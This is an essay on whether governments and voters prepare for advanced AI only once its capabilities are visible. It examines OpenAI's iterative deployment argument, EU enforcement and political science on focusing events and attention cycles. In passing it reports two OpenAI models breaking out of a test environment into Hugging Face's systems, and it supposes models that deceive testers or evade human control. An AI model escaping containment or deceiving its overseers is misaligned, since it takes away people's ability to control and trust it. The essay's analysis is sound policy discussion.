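# Does society prepare for advanced AI only once its capabilities are visible?

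## What does it mean that readiness follows visible capabilities?

Many arguments about when to build and release advanced AI assume that governments, voters and regulators prepare for a technology only once they can see what it does. If so, years of warning before the systems exist do little to help a society prepare, and it might as well prepare later.

Much of the premise's appeal comes from the recent history of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. These models were already publicly known by mid-2022, since the American company OpenAI had published papers on GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reports that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 80 countries rose from 1,247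 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. Members of the US Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. By December 2023, the United States had an executive order on AI, Britain had a state institute to study AI safety, and European Union negotiators had reached a deal on a general AI law.

Enacted law changed much less. Of those 181 bills, Congress passed one. Across 128 countries, the number of new laws that mention AI fell from 39 to 28, and only two of the 28 had AI as their main subject. ChatGPT's first full year brought a lot of discussion but rather little law, so whether society prepared depends largely on what counts as preparing.

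### Readiness and its parts

Readiness is how well a society could limit the harm from advanced AI if it arrived now. It has three parts. The first is governance capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, legal powers and money that let public bodies make and enforce rules. The second is binding rules, as opposed to pledges and guidelines. The third is public understanding of what the systems can do and how they might do damage. Readiness does not include salience, which is the attention an issue gets from the public, the press and lawmakers compared with other issues. Salience may or may not lead to readiness, and the 2,175 mentions measure only salience.

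This definition of readiness is close to what Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call resilience, meaning a society's capacity to identify risks from AI, find responses and carry them out, taking as given which AI capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Readiness is a little wider because it also includes rules on what developers may build or release. Neither covers the engineering work of making a model less likely to misbehave. Bernardi and colleagues treat shared awareness and institutional capacity as separate conditions for a response. Smoking shows why, since decades passed between a wide understanding of the harm and the measures that reduced it.

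With AI, too, public concern, legislation and understanding have not risen together. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, a survey of 11,201 American adults from the summer of 2023, 52 percent felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The figure had been 38 percent in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, and 37 percent in 2021, according to Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023). This new concern produced almost no federal law that year. It did not always come with understanding either. For each of the eight uses of AI Pew asked about, between 35 and 49 percent of people were unsure what effect AI was having.

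Europe has had the opposite problem, a law without enough people to enforce it. Under the AI Act, which EU lawmakers adopted in 2024, each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to name its enforcement authorities and a single point of contact. In March 2026 the European Commission's list of contact points had eight entries, as Marcelin noted in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, though a country missing from the list may still have a regulator. The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. In August 2026 its AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The office's evaluation unit then had 36 staff, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A team that size with legal powers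 is useful, but much of the machinery for enforcing the law was still missing two years after its adoption.

### Actual and visible capability

Actual capability is what the best AI systems can do, including systems that their developers have not shown to anyone. Visible capability is what outsiders have seen AI systems do. Visible capability can lag behind because a developer may use a finished model for its own research long before releasing it, or never release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on such internal use, cautiously notes that the public learns what a released system can do at around the time of release, but that it is unclear whether anyone assesses internal systems in the same way. The gap may well grow. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected laboratories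 to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. These are opinions from a small sample, but the interviewees know the laboratories.

A capability can become visible in five main ways. People can use the system, as they did with ChatGPT. Its developer can demonstrate it; most people who heard of GPT-2 in 2019 came across it this way, through samples of its prose. Testers inside or outside the company can publish results. An incident can reveal behavior nobody asked for. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Insiders can also speak out. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years as a researcher at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and warned people, in posts that reached 100 million, not to underestimate the technology,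 according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

Published tests, testimony and direct use reach different audiences and deserve different amounts of trust. A published test may be precise but have only a few hundred readers. Testimony can reach much of the public within days, but listeners cannot check it. Direct use seems to be the most persuasive, since users need no expert to interpret what they see.

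The list deliberately excludes forecasts. Bernardi and colleagues point out that reports on the computing power behind a large training run can indicate, before a system exists, where new abilities are likely to appear. Such reports concern capabilities nobody has seen yet, and the dispute is about whether institutions will act on that kind of information.

Testing the premise requires deciding beforehand what counts as visible. Here, a capability is visible once outsiders have seen it by any of the five routes, whether or not legislators noticed. Without a fixed standard, a defender of the premise could dismiss almost any counterexample by saying that the capability was not yet visible in the relevant sense, which would make the premise true by definition. GPT-3, for example, was visible in 2020 to researchers and to programmers with access, but effectively invisible to a typical legislator.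 By the standard used here, the language models of 2020 were visible for more than two years before legislators' attention jumped, so visibility alone was not enough. Perhaps legislators respond once a great many people have encountered a capability themselves.

### Three versions of the claim

The premise comes in three strengths, and they call for different evidence.

The strong version of the claim is that time to prepare produces almost no readiness unless the systems are already visible. A rule, an agency or a body of trained staff would count against it if somebody set it up because of a forecast and it later limited harm when the systems came. Bernardi and colleagues report one possible case, in which two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks because they anticipated the spread of AI that finds software vulnerabilities.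 The program dates from 2023, however, so a defender of the claim can answer that visible chatbots prompted it. That answer weakens the claim, because it concedes that officials who have seen one capability will prepare for another that they have not seen.

According to the moderate version, before advanced systems are visible, society develops ideas, trains people and drafts rules, but does not pass laws or build public support. This would be too pessimistic if a legislature passed a binding AI law based only on forecasts of a capability that had not yet appeared. If the early drafts and experts turned out to be useless, say because they had prepared for the wrong technology, the strong version would be closer to the truth.

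Some policy advice assumes that early planning is useful. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) urge governments to write contingency plans now and tie them to observable triggers, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. They note that defense planners do not wait for agreement on how likely a war is before they plan for it. The advice is sensible, but governments may not follow it, and Sarma and colleagues say that decisionmakers have made too little use of forecasts in the past.

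The weak version is only that readiness grows faster once capabilities are visible. It would be refuted if a capability came into view and readiness grew no faster than before, or shrank. The parliamentary record fits the weak version on salience. Mentions of AI rose almost tenfold between 2016 and 2023, an average of a little under 40 percent a year, and in 2023 they rose by 74 percent. Legislators were already talking more about AI every few years, and the increase sped up after ChatGPT. The fall in new laws in 2023 is evidence against the weak version, though a single year is a short time for a legislature. US states passed 49 AI-related laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a chapter from the following year's index.

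The strong version implies the weak one if readiness grows at all, but the weak version doesn't imply the strong one, and assuming it does is the easiest mistake to make in this argument. The jump in attention after ChatGPT is good evidence for the weak version but almost none for the strong one. Work done before 2023 could still have achieved a great deal, such as producing the drafts and training the specialists that lawmakers turned to once they were in a hurry.

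### Why the claim matters

Suppose the arrival of advanced AI carries a one-off chance of catastrophe that preparation can reduce. A footnote in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* explains that the philosopher Toby Ord calls this transition risk, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier called it step risk. Delay then reduces the danger only to the extent that people use the time to prepare. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the situation to that of a heart patient who could postpone a risky operation in the hope of a safer method. Waiting makes sense if the surgeons are getting better, but the disease continues to progress in the meantime.

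The disease in this comparison stands for background hazard, the yearly risk of death or catastrophe that continues while people hold back a risky technology. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, aging and other causes, and also includes the risk of catastrophes unrelated to AI.

In many of the cases he models, Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly to the point where they could deploy an advanced AI system, then pause briefly before deploying it. His technical reason is that safety researchers learn faster from working with the real system than from guessing at its design. The claim that institutional readiness follows visible capabilities, if true, would be an independent reason for the same timing. On the strong version of that claim, a year's delay before the systems are visible leaves laws, agencies and voters roughly where they were, even if the laboratories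 use the year well. On the moderate version, the year produces draft policies and trained people, whose value depends on somebody using them later. On the weak version, a year before the systems are visible is less productive than a year after, by an amount that still has to be estimated.

But the two reasons are in some tension, because a visible danger might well hurry a legislature along and still leave it too slow for Bostrom's pause. The most productive part of that pause lasts perhaps weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress. The EU needed two years to get from a law in force to full powers of enforcement over general-purpose models.

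The question now has practical importance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on developers to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up, and added that "we must make wise use of the time we gain" (Amodei, 2026). He says he changed his mind partly because of the speed of progress since that summer, so his appeal is itself a response to capabilities he had already seen.

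### Milestones

Much of the evidence depends on the order of a few events. The dates for 2023 come from Stanford HAI, and those for European enforcement come from Stan and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and at first withholds the full model.
- May 2020: OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3, a much larger successor.
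- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies sign voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden issues an executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit and announces its AI Safety Institute.
- 9 December 2023: EU negotiators reach a deal on the AI Act.
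- August 2024: The AI Act enters into force, with most duties to follow in stages.
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a safety law for developers of the most advanced models.
- July 2026: Two OpenAI models break out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.
- 2 August 2026: The EU's AI Office gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.
- 24 August 2026: The AI Office sends model providers its first formal requests for information.
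- September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and Amodei calls for a slower pace.

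## How does the claim support releasing AI step by step?

If institutions respond only to capabilities they can see, a developer that wants society to be ready has a reason to show its systems early. OpenAI has used this reasoning to defend iterative deployment, the practice of releasing increasingly capable AI systems so that developers and society can learn from each one before the next. OpenAI's argument for the practice has changed a good deal since 2019.

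### OpenAI's argument from 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI released only a much smaller version of GPT-2. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said it feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation and spam. In May it adopted what it called staged release, which meant releasing larger versions one at a time so that people could study each one and discuss its effects.

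The four versions of GPT-2 had 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They came out about three months apart, and outside researchers studied them in the meantime. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI cited the small size of the last increase as a reason for releasing the full model in November, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Because of the pauses, what researchers learned about one version could change the decision about the next.

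In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI discussed in *Planning for AGI and beyond* how the world should approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition would let people and institutions experience the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. They could work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI added that planning "in a vacuum" was very difficult because most expert predictions had been wrong. This argument falls somewhere between the moderate and strong versions of the claim that readiness follows visible capabilities. OpenAI also said that it would change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because deployment was speeding up an unsafe race.

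OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) made the case more confidently than the company had in 2019, when it treated release as a risk to take in stages. The document distinguished a world in which AGI arrives in one jump from one in which AI improves continuously, and OpenAI had come to believe in the second. In that world, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment itself "aids rather than opposes safety".

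In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI was less sure that society would adapt. It called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense". It also said that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might develop and spread at unprecedented speed, in which case typical regulation might not do much.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the older view in *Our principles* in April 2026. Altman (2026) wrote that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, which takes time and cannot happen in isolation. He added that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". Alignment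 is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

In September, Altman said that the safety frameworks of earlier years had concentrated on deploying finished models and that the industry now had to make development itself safe, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh, since a threshold with an independent judge would be a real limit, but whether the proposal sets one depends on who the judge is.

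The pause between steps was central to OpenAI's GPT-2 release. In 2023 it was something that might become important later, and it played little part in the 2025 case for deployment. By 2026 OpenAI wanted to bring the pause back, preferably with the whole industry pausing together.

### The argument in five premises

OpenAI has never set the argument out formally, but it seems to need five premises:

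1. Society adapts only to what it experiences.
2. Releasing an AI system gives society that experience.
3. Early systems are low-stakes, so society can afford the mistakes it makes with them.
4. Lessons from early systems carry over to later ones.
5. Society adapts to each system before the next one arrives.

If all five hold, developers should release each system as they build it rather than hold back until they have a very capable one.

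The first two premises are about institutions and the people in them, and political scientists and pollsters can test them. The premises that early systems are low-stakes and that their lessons carry over are mostly about technology. The last premise compares how fast institutions adapt with how fast developers release systems, and developers control the pace of release. A critic can therefore accept everything OpenAI believes about governments and still reject its conclusion on engineering grounds.

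The case for release depends on how strictly we read "only" in the first premise. On the strong version of the claim about readiness, release is close to indispensable, because nothing else, short of some other way of showing the system, gets institutions to act. On the moderate version, release turns drafts into laws. On the weak version, it merely speeds up preparation that was happening anyway, and that benefit may be too small to justify much risk.

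Releasing a model may not give society the relevant experience. According to OpenAI, most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. Someone who uses a model to write emails learns how well it writes emails, but not whether it can find flaws in a bank's software.

The low-stakes premise was reasonable for GPT-2, which could write a few good paragraphs before drifting off topic. It is harder to maintain now, and Altman has partly stopped relying on it. Revell (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* that in October 2026 he argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them. He may be right, but he is now arguing that the benefits justify the harm from mistakes, rather than that the harm is small.

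OpenAI conceded in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. He doubted that OpenAI's releases would always fit this pattern (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

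The argument is also in tension with itself. If institutions can't prepare for what they haven't seen, living with today's chatbot shouldn't prepare them for tomorrow's autonomous agent. The argument therefore works only if institutions have some foresight. The sensible resolution is that they can prepare for systems slightly beyond their experience. The argument then holds only for small steps, which is Trager's condition.

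The premise about pace has the least support. Altman expected GPT-4 to transform the software industry in 2023. It didn't, he said in an August 2026 interview, because the economy has "huge inertia" (summarized by the Chinese site 虎嗅网 in *奥特曼最新采访*, 2026). He considers the inertia good because it makes the transition smoother. It does slow the disruption, but an agency that still works as it did in 2022 hasn't learned how to regulate AI, and the next model will be released whether or not the agency is ready.

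### Why gradual might be safer than sudden

OpenAI also argues that a gradual transition to AGI is safer than a sudden one. A developer could work in secret and release a powerful system all at once, or it could reach the same system in the same year after releasing a series of weaker ones. The gradual approach lets people make their first mistakes with weak systems and correct them, whereas a sudden release requires them to get everything right on the first attempt.

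The comparison depends on the premise that society adapts only to what it experiences, which is what makes a sudden transition so dangerous. If governments could prepare equally well from forecasts, the secretive developer could announce its plans ten years ahead, and legislators would spend the decade passing laws and training inspectors. The final release would still be sudden, but they would be ready for it.

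Part of the case holds without that assumption, because the developer also learns from release. Millions of users find faults that a test team misses, and OpenAI has always counted this among the benefits. But this is a reason to collect evidence from real use, which a developer might get from a limited group of users. It does not show that voters and legislators need to encounter each new system.

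"Gradual" can also mean either that the steps are small or that they are far apart, and OpenAI's argument depends on both. Ten small releases in a year may be as hard for a parliament to adjust to as one large one.

### Critics and replies

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) relied on this distinction in the best-known criticism of the 2023 document, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He imagined the oil company ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, while continuing to pump oil until then. He argued that a developer that believed in gradualism would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

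Alexander also complained that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" by bringing dangerous systems closer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031, which left safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. He thought the change in the forecast was somewhat exaggerated, and a forecast can't show how much of the acceleration OpenAI caused.

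He also supplied the best replies he could think of, guessing at what OpenAI might say. All of them hold that losing some time now can buy more valuable time later:

- A careful developer with a two-year lead should keep it for the period just before dangerous systems appear, when researchers have something worth studying. If it slows down now, less careful rivals catch up.
- If researchers find the efficient methods early, further progress will depend on ever larger computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. If they don't, a moderately superhuman AI might find those methods itself and improve very quickly.
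- At some point an AI will do something frightening but limited, and governments will respond. It would be better if this happened five years before the worst dangers than five months before, and faster progress now might lengthen the interval.

The last reply depends directly on the claim that institutions wait for visible evidence. The other two would hold even if governments planned well ahead. Alexander doubted all three. Leads had not lasted, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. The safety researchers he knew already had more than enough to study. And the plan would work only if companies became responsible just when doing so got expensive, and governments responded well to the frightening event.

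His point about waiting deserves the most weight because OpenAI has since moved toward it. Altman and Pachocki asked for a way to slow development so that society could keep pace, so they accepted that society might otherwise fall behind.

Another critic focused on the technology rather than the schedule. Altman had sent him a draft of the 2023 document, and he later published his comments. He did not think deploying weak systems would help with problems that allow only one attempt, or smooth out the sharp changes he expected in AI itself. He said researchers could learn from existing systems in other ways, such as by studying their inner workings, and that safety researchers would have years of useful work if work on capabilities were halted.

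OpenAI's 2025 statement partly answers this by saying that AI has become more useful steadily, without a jump. Altman added in the August interview that the predicted doomsday had not come and that people should update on the evidence. That is a fair point against anyone who expected disaster from chatbots, but a much weaker one against anyone who expects trouble from systems capable enough to evade human control, because we can infer little about such systems from good experience with ones that lack this ability. OpenAI's 2023 document also allowed that the final stages might go quickly.

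In 2025 OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who took part in the 2019 decision, replied that the caution did not come from that belief and that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He worried that OpenAI's account shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone with a concern would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise the company would "just keep shipping", as Nolan quotes him.

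The record mostly supports him. In 2019 OpenAI's stated reasons concerned misuse of GPT-2 itself, and from May onward it released the model in steps and published what it learned. He overstates slightly, because staged release revised the February decision to withhold the model, as MIT Technology Review reported at the time. In 2026 Altman partly conceded the point, writing that the worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced" but had led the company to discover iterative deployment.

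Whether the worry was misplaced is harder to know than he suggests. Nobody found serious misuse, but the full model came out only after nine months of study, and OpenAI acknowledged then that it could not be aware of all threats. But by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so its restraint can't have been the only thing preventing harm.

The dispute matters for the claim about readiness because, if concern counts as alarmism until harm is visible, developers will wait for visible evidence, just as governments do according to the claim, and nobody will prepare early.

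OpenAI has a financial interest in its conclusion that releasing models is good for safety, because it makes money by releasing them. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted that the new view fitted the company's commercial strategy well, and the psychologist Gary Marcus told Nolan that the 2025 statement felt like "marketing".

In 2023 OpenAI limited commercial pressure by capping its shareholders' returns and letting a nonprofit override its commercial interests. These safeguards have since weakened. After the company's restructuring, the nonprofit kept full control only over safety and security decisions, according to critics in *Not For Private Gain* (2026). Altman told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must set the pace (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). He owns no shares in OpenAI. Greg Brockman,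 its president and a co-author of the November 2026 statement, has a stake worth at least $30 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*, 2026).

A company's interest in an argument doesn't determine whether the argument is sound. Skeptics questioned OpenAI's motives both when it withheld GPT-2, which they called a publicity stunt, and when it defended release, which they called marketing. The company's interest matters most where outsiders have to take its word, especially on how dangerous an unreleased model is and whether its safeguards work. Independent testing is the obvious remedy. OpenAI called for audits before release in 2023, and in November 2026 it said it was bringing in researchers from the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, according to 凤凰网.

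### What follows if the premise is true

Even if governments and voters act only on what they can see, it doesn't follow that developers should release their systems, because release is only one way to make a capability visible. While OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 model, newspapers wrote about it and researchers argued over it based on published samples and a demonstration for reporters. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also involved an unreleased model, as the Not For Private Gain letter points out. The public learned of a dangerous capability that no customer had used. In November, Altman responded to such incidents by saying that the only known way to make the technology safe is to confront reality. But confronting reality did not require release in the Hugging Face case, because the break-in happened during a test.

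If using AI directly persuades people, that would justify some kind of release, but not releasing every system at full strength to everyone. OpenAI itself lists intermediate options, such as limiting a model to trusted users or releasing tools the AI has developed instead of the AI.

Releasing models also speeds up development by attracting rivals and investment. OpenAI named an unsafe race as a reason to change course in 2023, and by November 2026 Altman was calling the race dynamic "a bad thing" and asking for more caution, according to *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026). Altman did not conclude that OpenAI should stop releasing models.

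The premise makes this acceleration more harmful than it first appears. If institutions learn little before they see a system and a lot afterward, a release that brings the next system forward cuts into the months when they learn most. A defender can't dismiss this loss by saying that months spent with a chatbot teach nobody how to handle an autonomous agent, because the case for releasing the chatbot depends on those lessons carrying over. Anyone who holds all five premises should want developers to release early and then wait, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

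## Why would governments and voters wait for visible evidence?

Political scientists were studying versions of OpenAI's premise that society adapts only to what it experiences decades before anyone applied it to AI. Their cases are mostly American and mostly concern older problems such as oil spills, poverty and floods. Several of their theories explain why a government might wait, but they differ on what it is waiting for.

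### Windows and disasters

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional aides and lobbyists in Washington to find out why government takes up some issues and ignores others. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) divides policymaking into three mostly separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, perhaps because a statistic worsens or a disaster strikes. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years and with no prospect of a vote. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in the national mood and pressure from organized groups.

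A law becomes likely only when attention, an available proposal and political will coincide, during a short period called a policy window. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* stresses that these windows are brief. Attention usually moves to another problem before anyone could draft a serious law from scratch, so the proposal has to exist before the window opens.

On Kingdon's account, years of warnings about future AI would produce drafts but no laws until something changed in the problem or politics stream. That is close to the moderate version of the claim about readiness. But a party that had promised an AI law could also pass one after winning an election, even if no new AI capability had become visible.

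Seeing a capability doesn't settle what kind of problem it is, either. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe Kingdon's framework as a way to explain policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. AI is an extreme case, since one model can look like a threat to jobs, a weapon, a consumer product or an asset in a contest with China. But the framework gives little help in predicting when a problem, a proposal and a favorable mood will coincide, though anyone can look back and find all three once a law has passed.

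A disaster can open a window for new policy. Birkland's *After Disaster* studies focusing events, which are sudden, widely noticed events that push an issue onto the political agenda. Its best-known case is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for fourteen years, partly because its two chambers disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter state ones. Legislators already knew that tankers could spill oil, but the accident made further deadlock embarrassing. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, seventeen months after the spill, and could move that fast because it had already spent years debating bills on the subject.

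The law required double hulls, but replacing thousands of single-hulled ships worldwide took 25 years, according to E&E News' *30 years later, Exxon Valdez’s legacy still gushes*. Almost all of the readiness lag, the time between a danger becoming visible and a response taking effect, therefore came after the vote.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Birkland finds that the accident had less concrete results than the oil spill, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarized. Many AI incidents will probably have intangible effects too. A model that deceives its testers, for example, leaves only a log file, which is less striking than a photograph of an oil-soaked bird. Campaigners who give loud early warnings about AI could also divide the parties before an event that might otherwise have united them.

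The oil case also shows a gap in the premise that society prepares once capabilities are visible. Everybody could see oil tankers in 1975, but Congress waited for visible harm. If AI follows the same pattern, letting the public try capable systems may not be enough to get laws passed, because people may see the capability and like it. ChatGPT's launch drew attention as a focusing event does, but it was unusual in being a popular product rather than a disaster.

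### Attention fades, but institutions can remain

The economist Anthony Downs was less interested in how attention begins than in how it ends. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public attention to a domestic problem usually moves through five stages:

1. Experts are alarmed but the public isn't, although conditions are usually worse now than they will be once people notice.
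2. A dramatic series of events alarms the public, which is also confident that somebody can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually realize that a solution would cost a great deal of money and require sacrifices from large groups, some of which benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over.
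5. The problem settles into a long period of low attention with occasional revivals.

The cycle is less bleak than it sounds because institutions created during a period of alarm can outlast it. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in the 1960s for its War on Poverty. It was still running programs after public attention to poverty had faded. Congress replaced the office a few years after he wrote, but some of its programs, including the Head Start preschools, survive.

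Downs relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for this activity, during or just after the peak of public concern. Activity then fell, but in areas where they could compare the periods before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66 percent higher after than before.

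The 66 percent figure is rough. For an area that peaked in the 1940s, such as defense, "before" covers only 1933 to 1939, and the federal government was growing anyway. Reorganizing an agency also doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Still, the direction of the result is consistent with Downs, and it is encouraging for anyone who expects attention to AI to be brief, if legislators create something durable while that attention lasts.

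It is harder to say whether attention to AI will be brief. According to Downs, problems that go through the cycle tend to share three features. A minority suffers from them much more than most people do, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. AI has the first two features, since scams and lost jobs hurt some people while many others find the tools useful. It lacks the third so far, because every few months a new model gives journalists something to write about. The public may therefore get bored with AI more slowly than it did with smog. But people could realize sooner what they would have to sacrifice, particularly if slowing AI down meant giving up products they use every day.

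In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (2000), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policy changes so little between bursts of attention. They describe the policy monopoly, in which a small community of agencies, firms and experts controls decisions in its field. Rules about who may take part keep others out, and a favorable policy image, a shared way of describing the subject, makes radical change hard to justify. Inside a monopoly, pressure in one direction provokes counterpressure, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. Occasionally a self-reinforcing process takes over. Politicians sense public concern and talk about the issue, which raises concern further, and a field that had barely moved for decades changes within a few years. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) calls this pattern of long stability and sudden change punctuated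 equilibrium, but notes that a large change is always under way in one field or another.

Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recount in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear power to make electricity "too cheap to meter", but by 1975 were just as sure that it was dangerous. That was four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. A public can evidently turn against a technology before its most famous accident, although in this case people had already seen from the atomic bomb what could go wrong.

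For AI, punctuated equilibrium implies that governments will pass very little law for years and then a great deal at once, and that the size of the response will poorly match the size of the trigger. It also implies that mistakes made in the rush could last. Baumgartner and Jones note that institutions can stay in place for decades and tend to keep producing the kind of outcome their original design favored. An agency founded in a panic over deepfakes might still focus mainly on deepfakes when the main danger is something else.

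### What voters reward

Politicians may also wait because preparing wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with US federal spending on natural disasters. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. Their data cover nearly every county and the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

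For each county and election, they related the vote share of the president's party to relief and preparedness spending per person over the previous three years. They controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous result in the county, national swings and permanent differences between counties. This meant comparing each county with itself at different elections, so the results can't be explained by lasting differences such as coastal counties getting more money and always voting a certain way.

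Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. Raising that spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one additional vote for roughly every $27,000. They detected no gain from preparedness spending, and most of their estimates of its effect were slightly below zero. The federal government also spent far more on relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness.

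Yet the preparedness money did a lot of good. A 1 percent increase over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with about $49.4 million less damage in the next cycle, or $7.37 saved for each dollar spent. Because flood defenses outlast a single presidential term, Healy and Malhotra also estimated the savings over all future years. Allowing for 4 percent interest and 6 percent annual wear, they estimated that each dollar spent saved about $15. They caution that this is an average, and that an additional dollar would save somewhat less if governments already fund the most urgent projects first. Even at half that return, neglecting preparedness would be expensive.

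It is less clear why voters ignore preparedness than the word "myopic" suggests. Money spent in the year before an election won about as many votes as money spent over three years, so voters weren't simply forgetting. Larger preparedness projects, which should be easier to notice, did no better than small ones. Voters rewarded money paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on collective purposes such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending paid that way.

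A 2022 survey-based study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor was more hopeful. It found that legislators underestimate how much voters care about preparing, according to the 2035 Initiative's summary, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. The two studies are compatible, since people can sincerely favor flood walls and still vote on other issues. But if legislators are mistaken, correcting them should be easier than changing how people vote.

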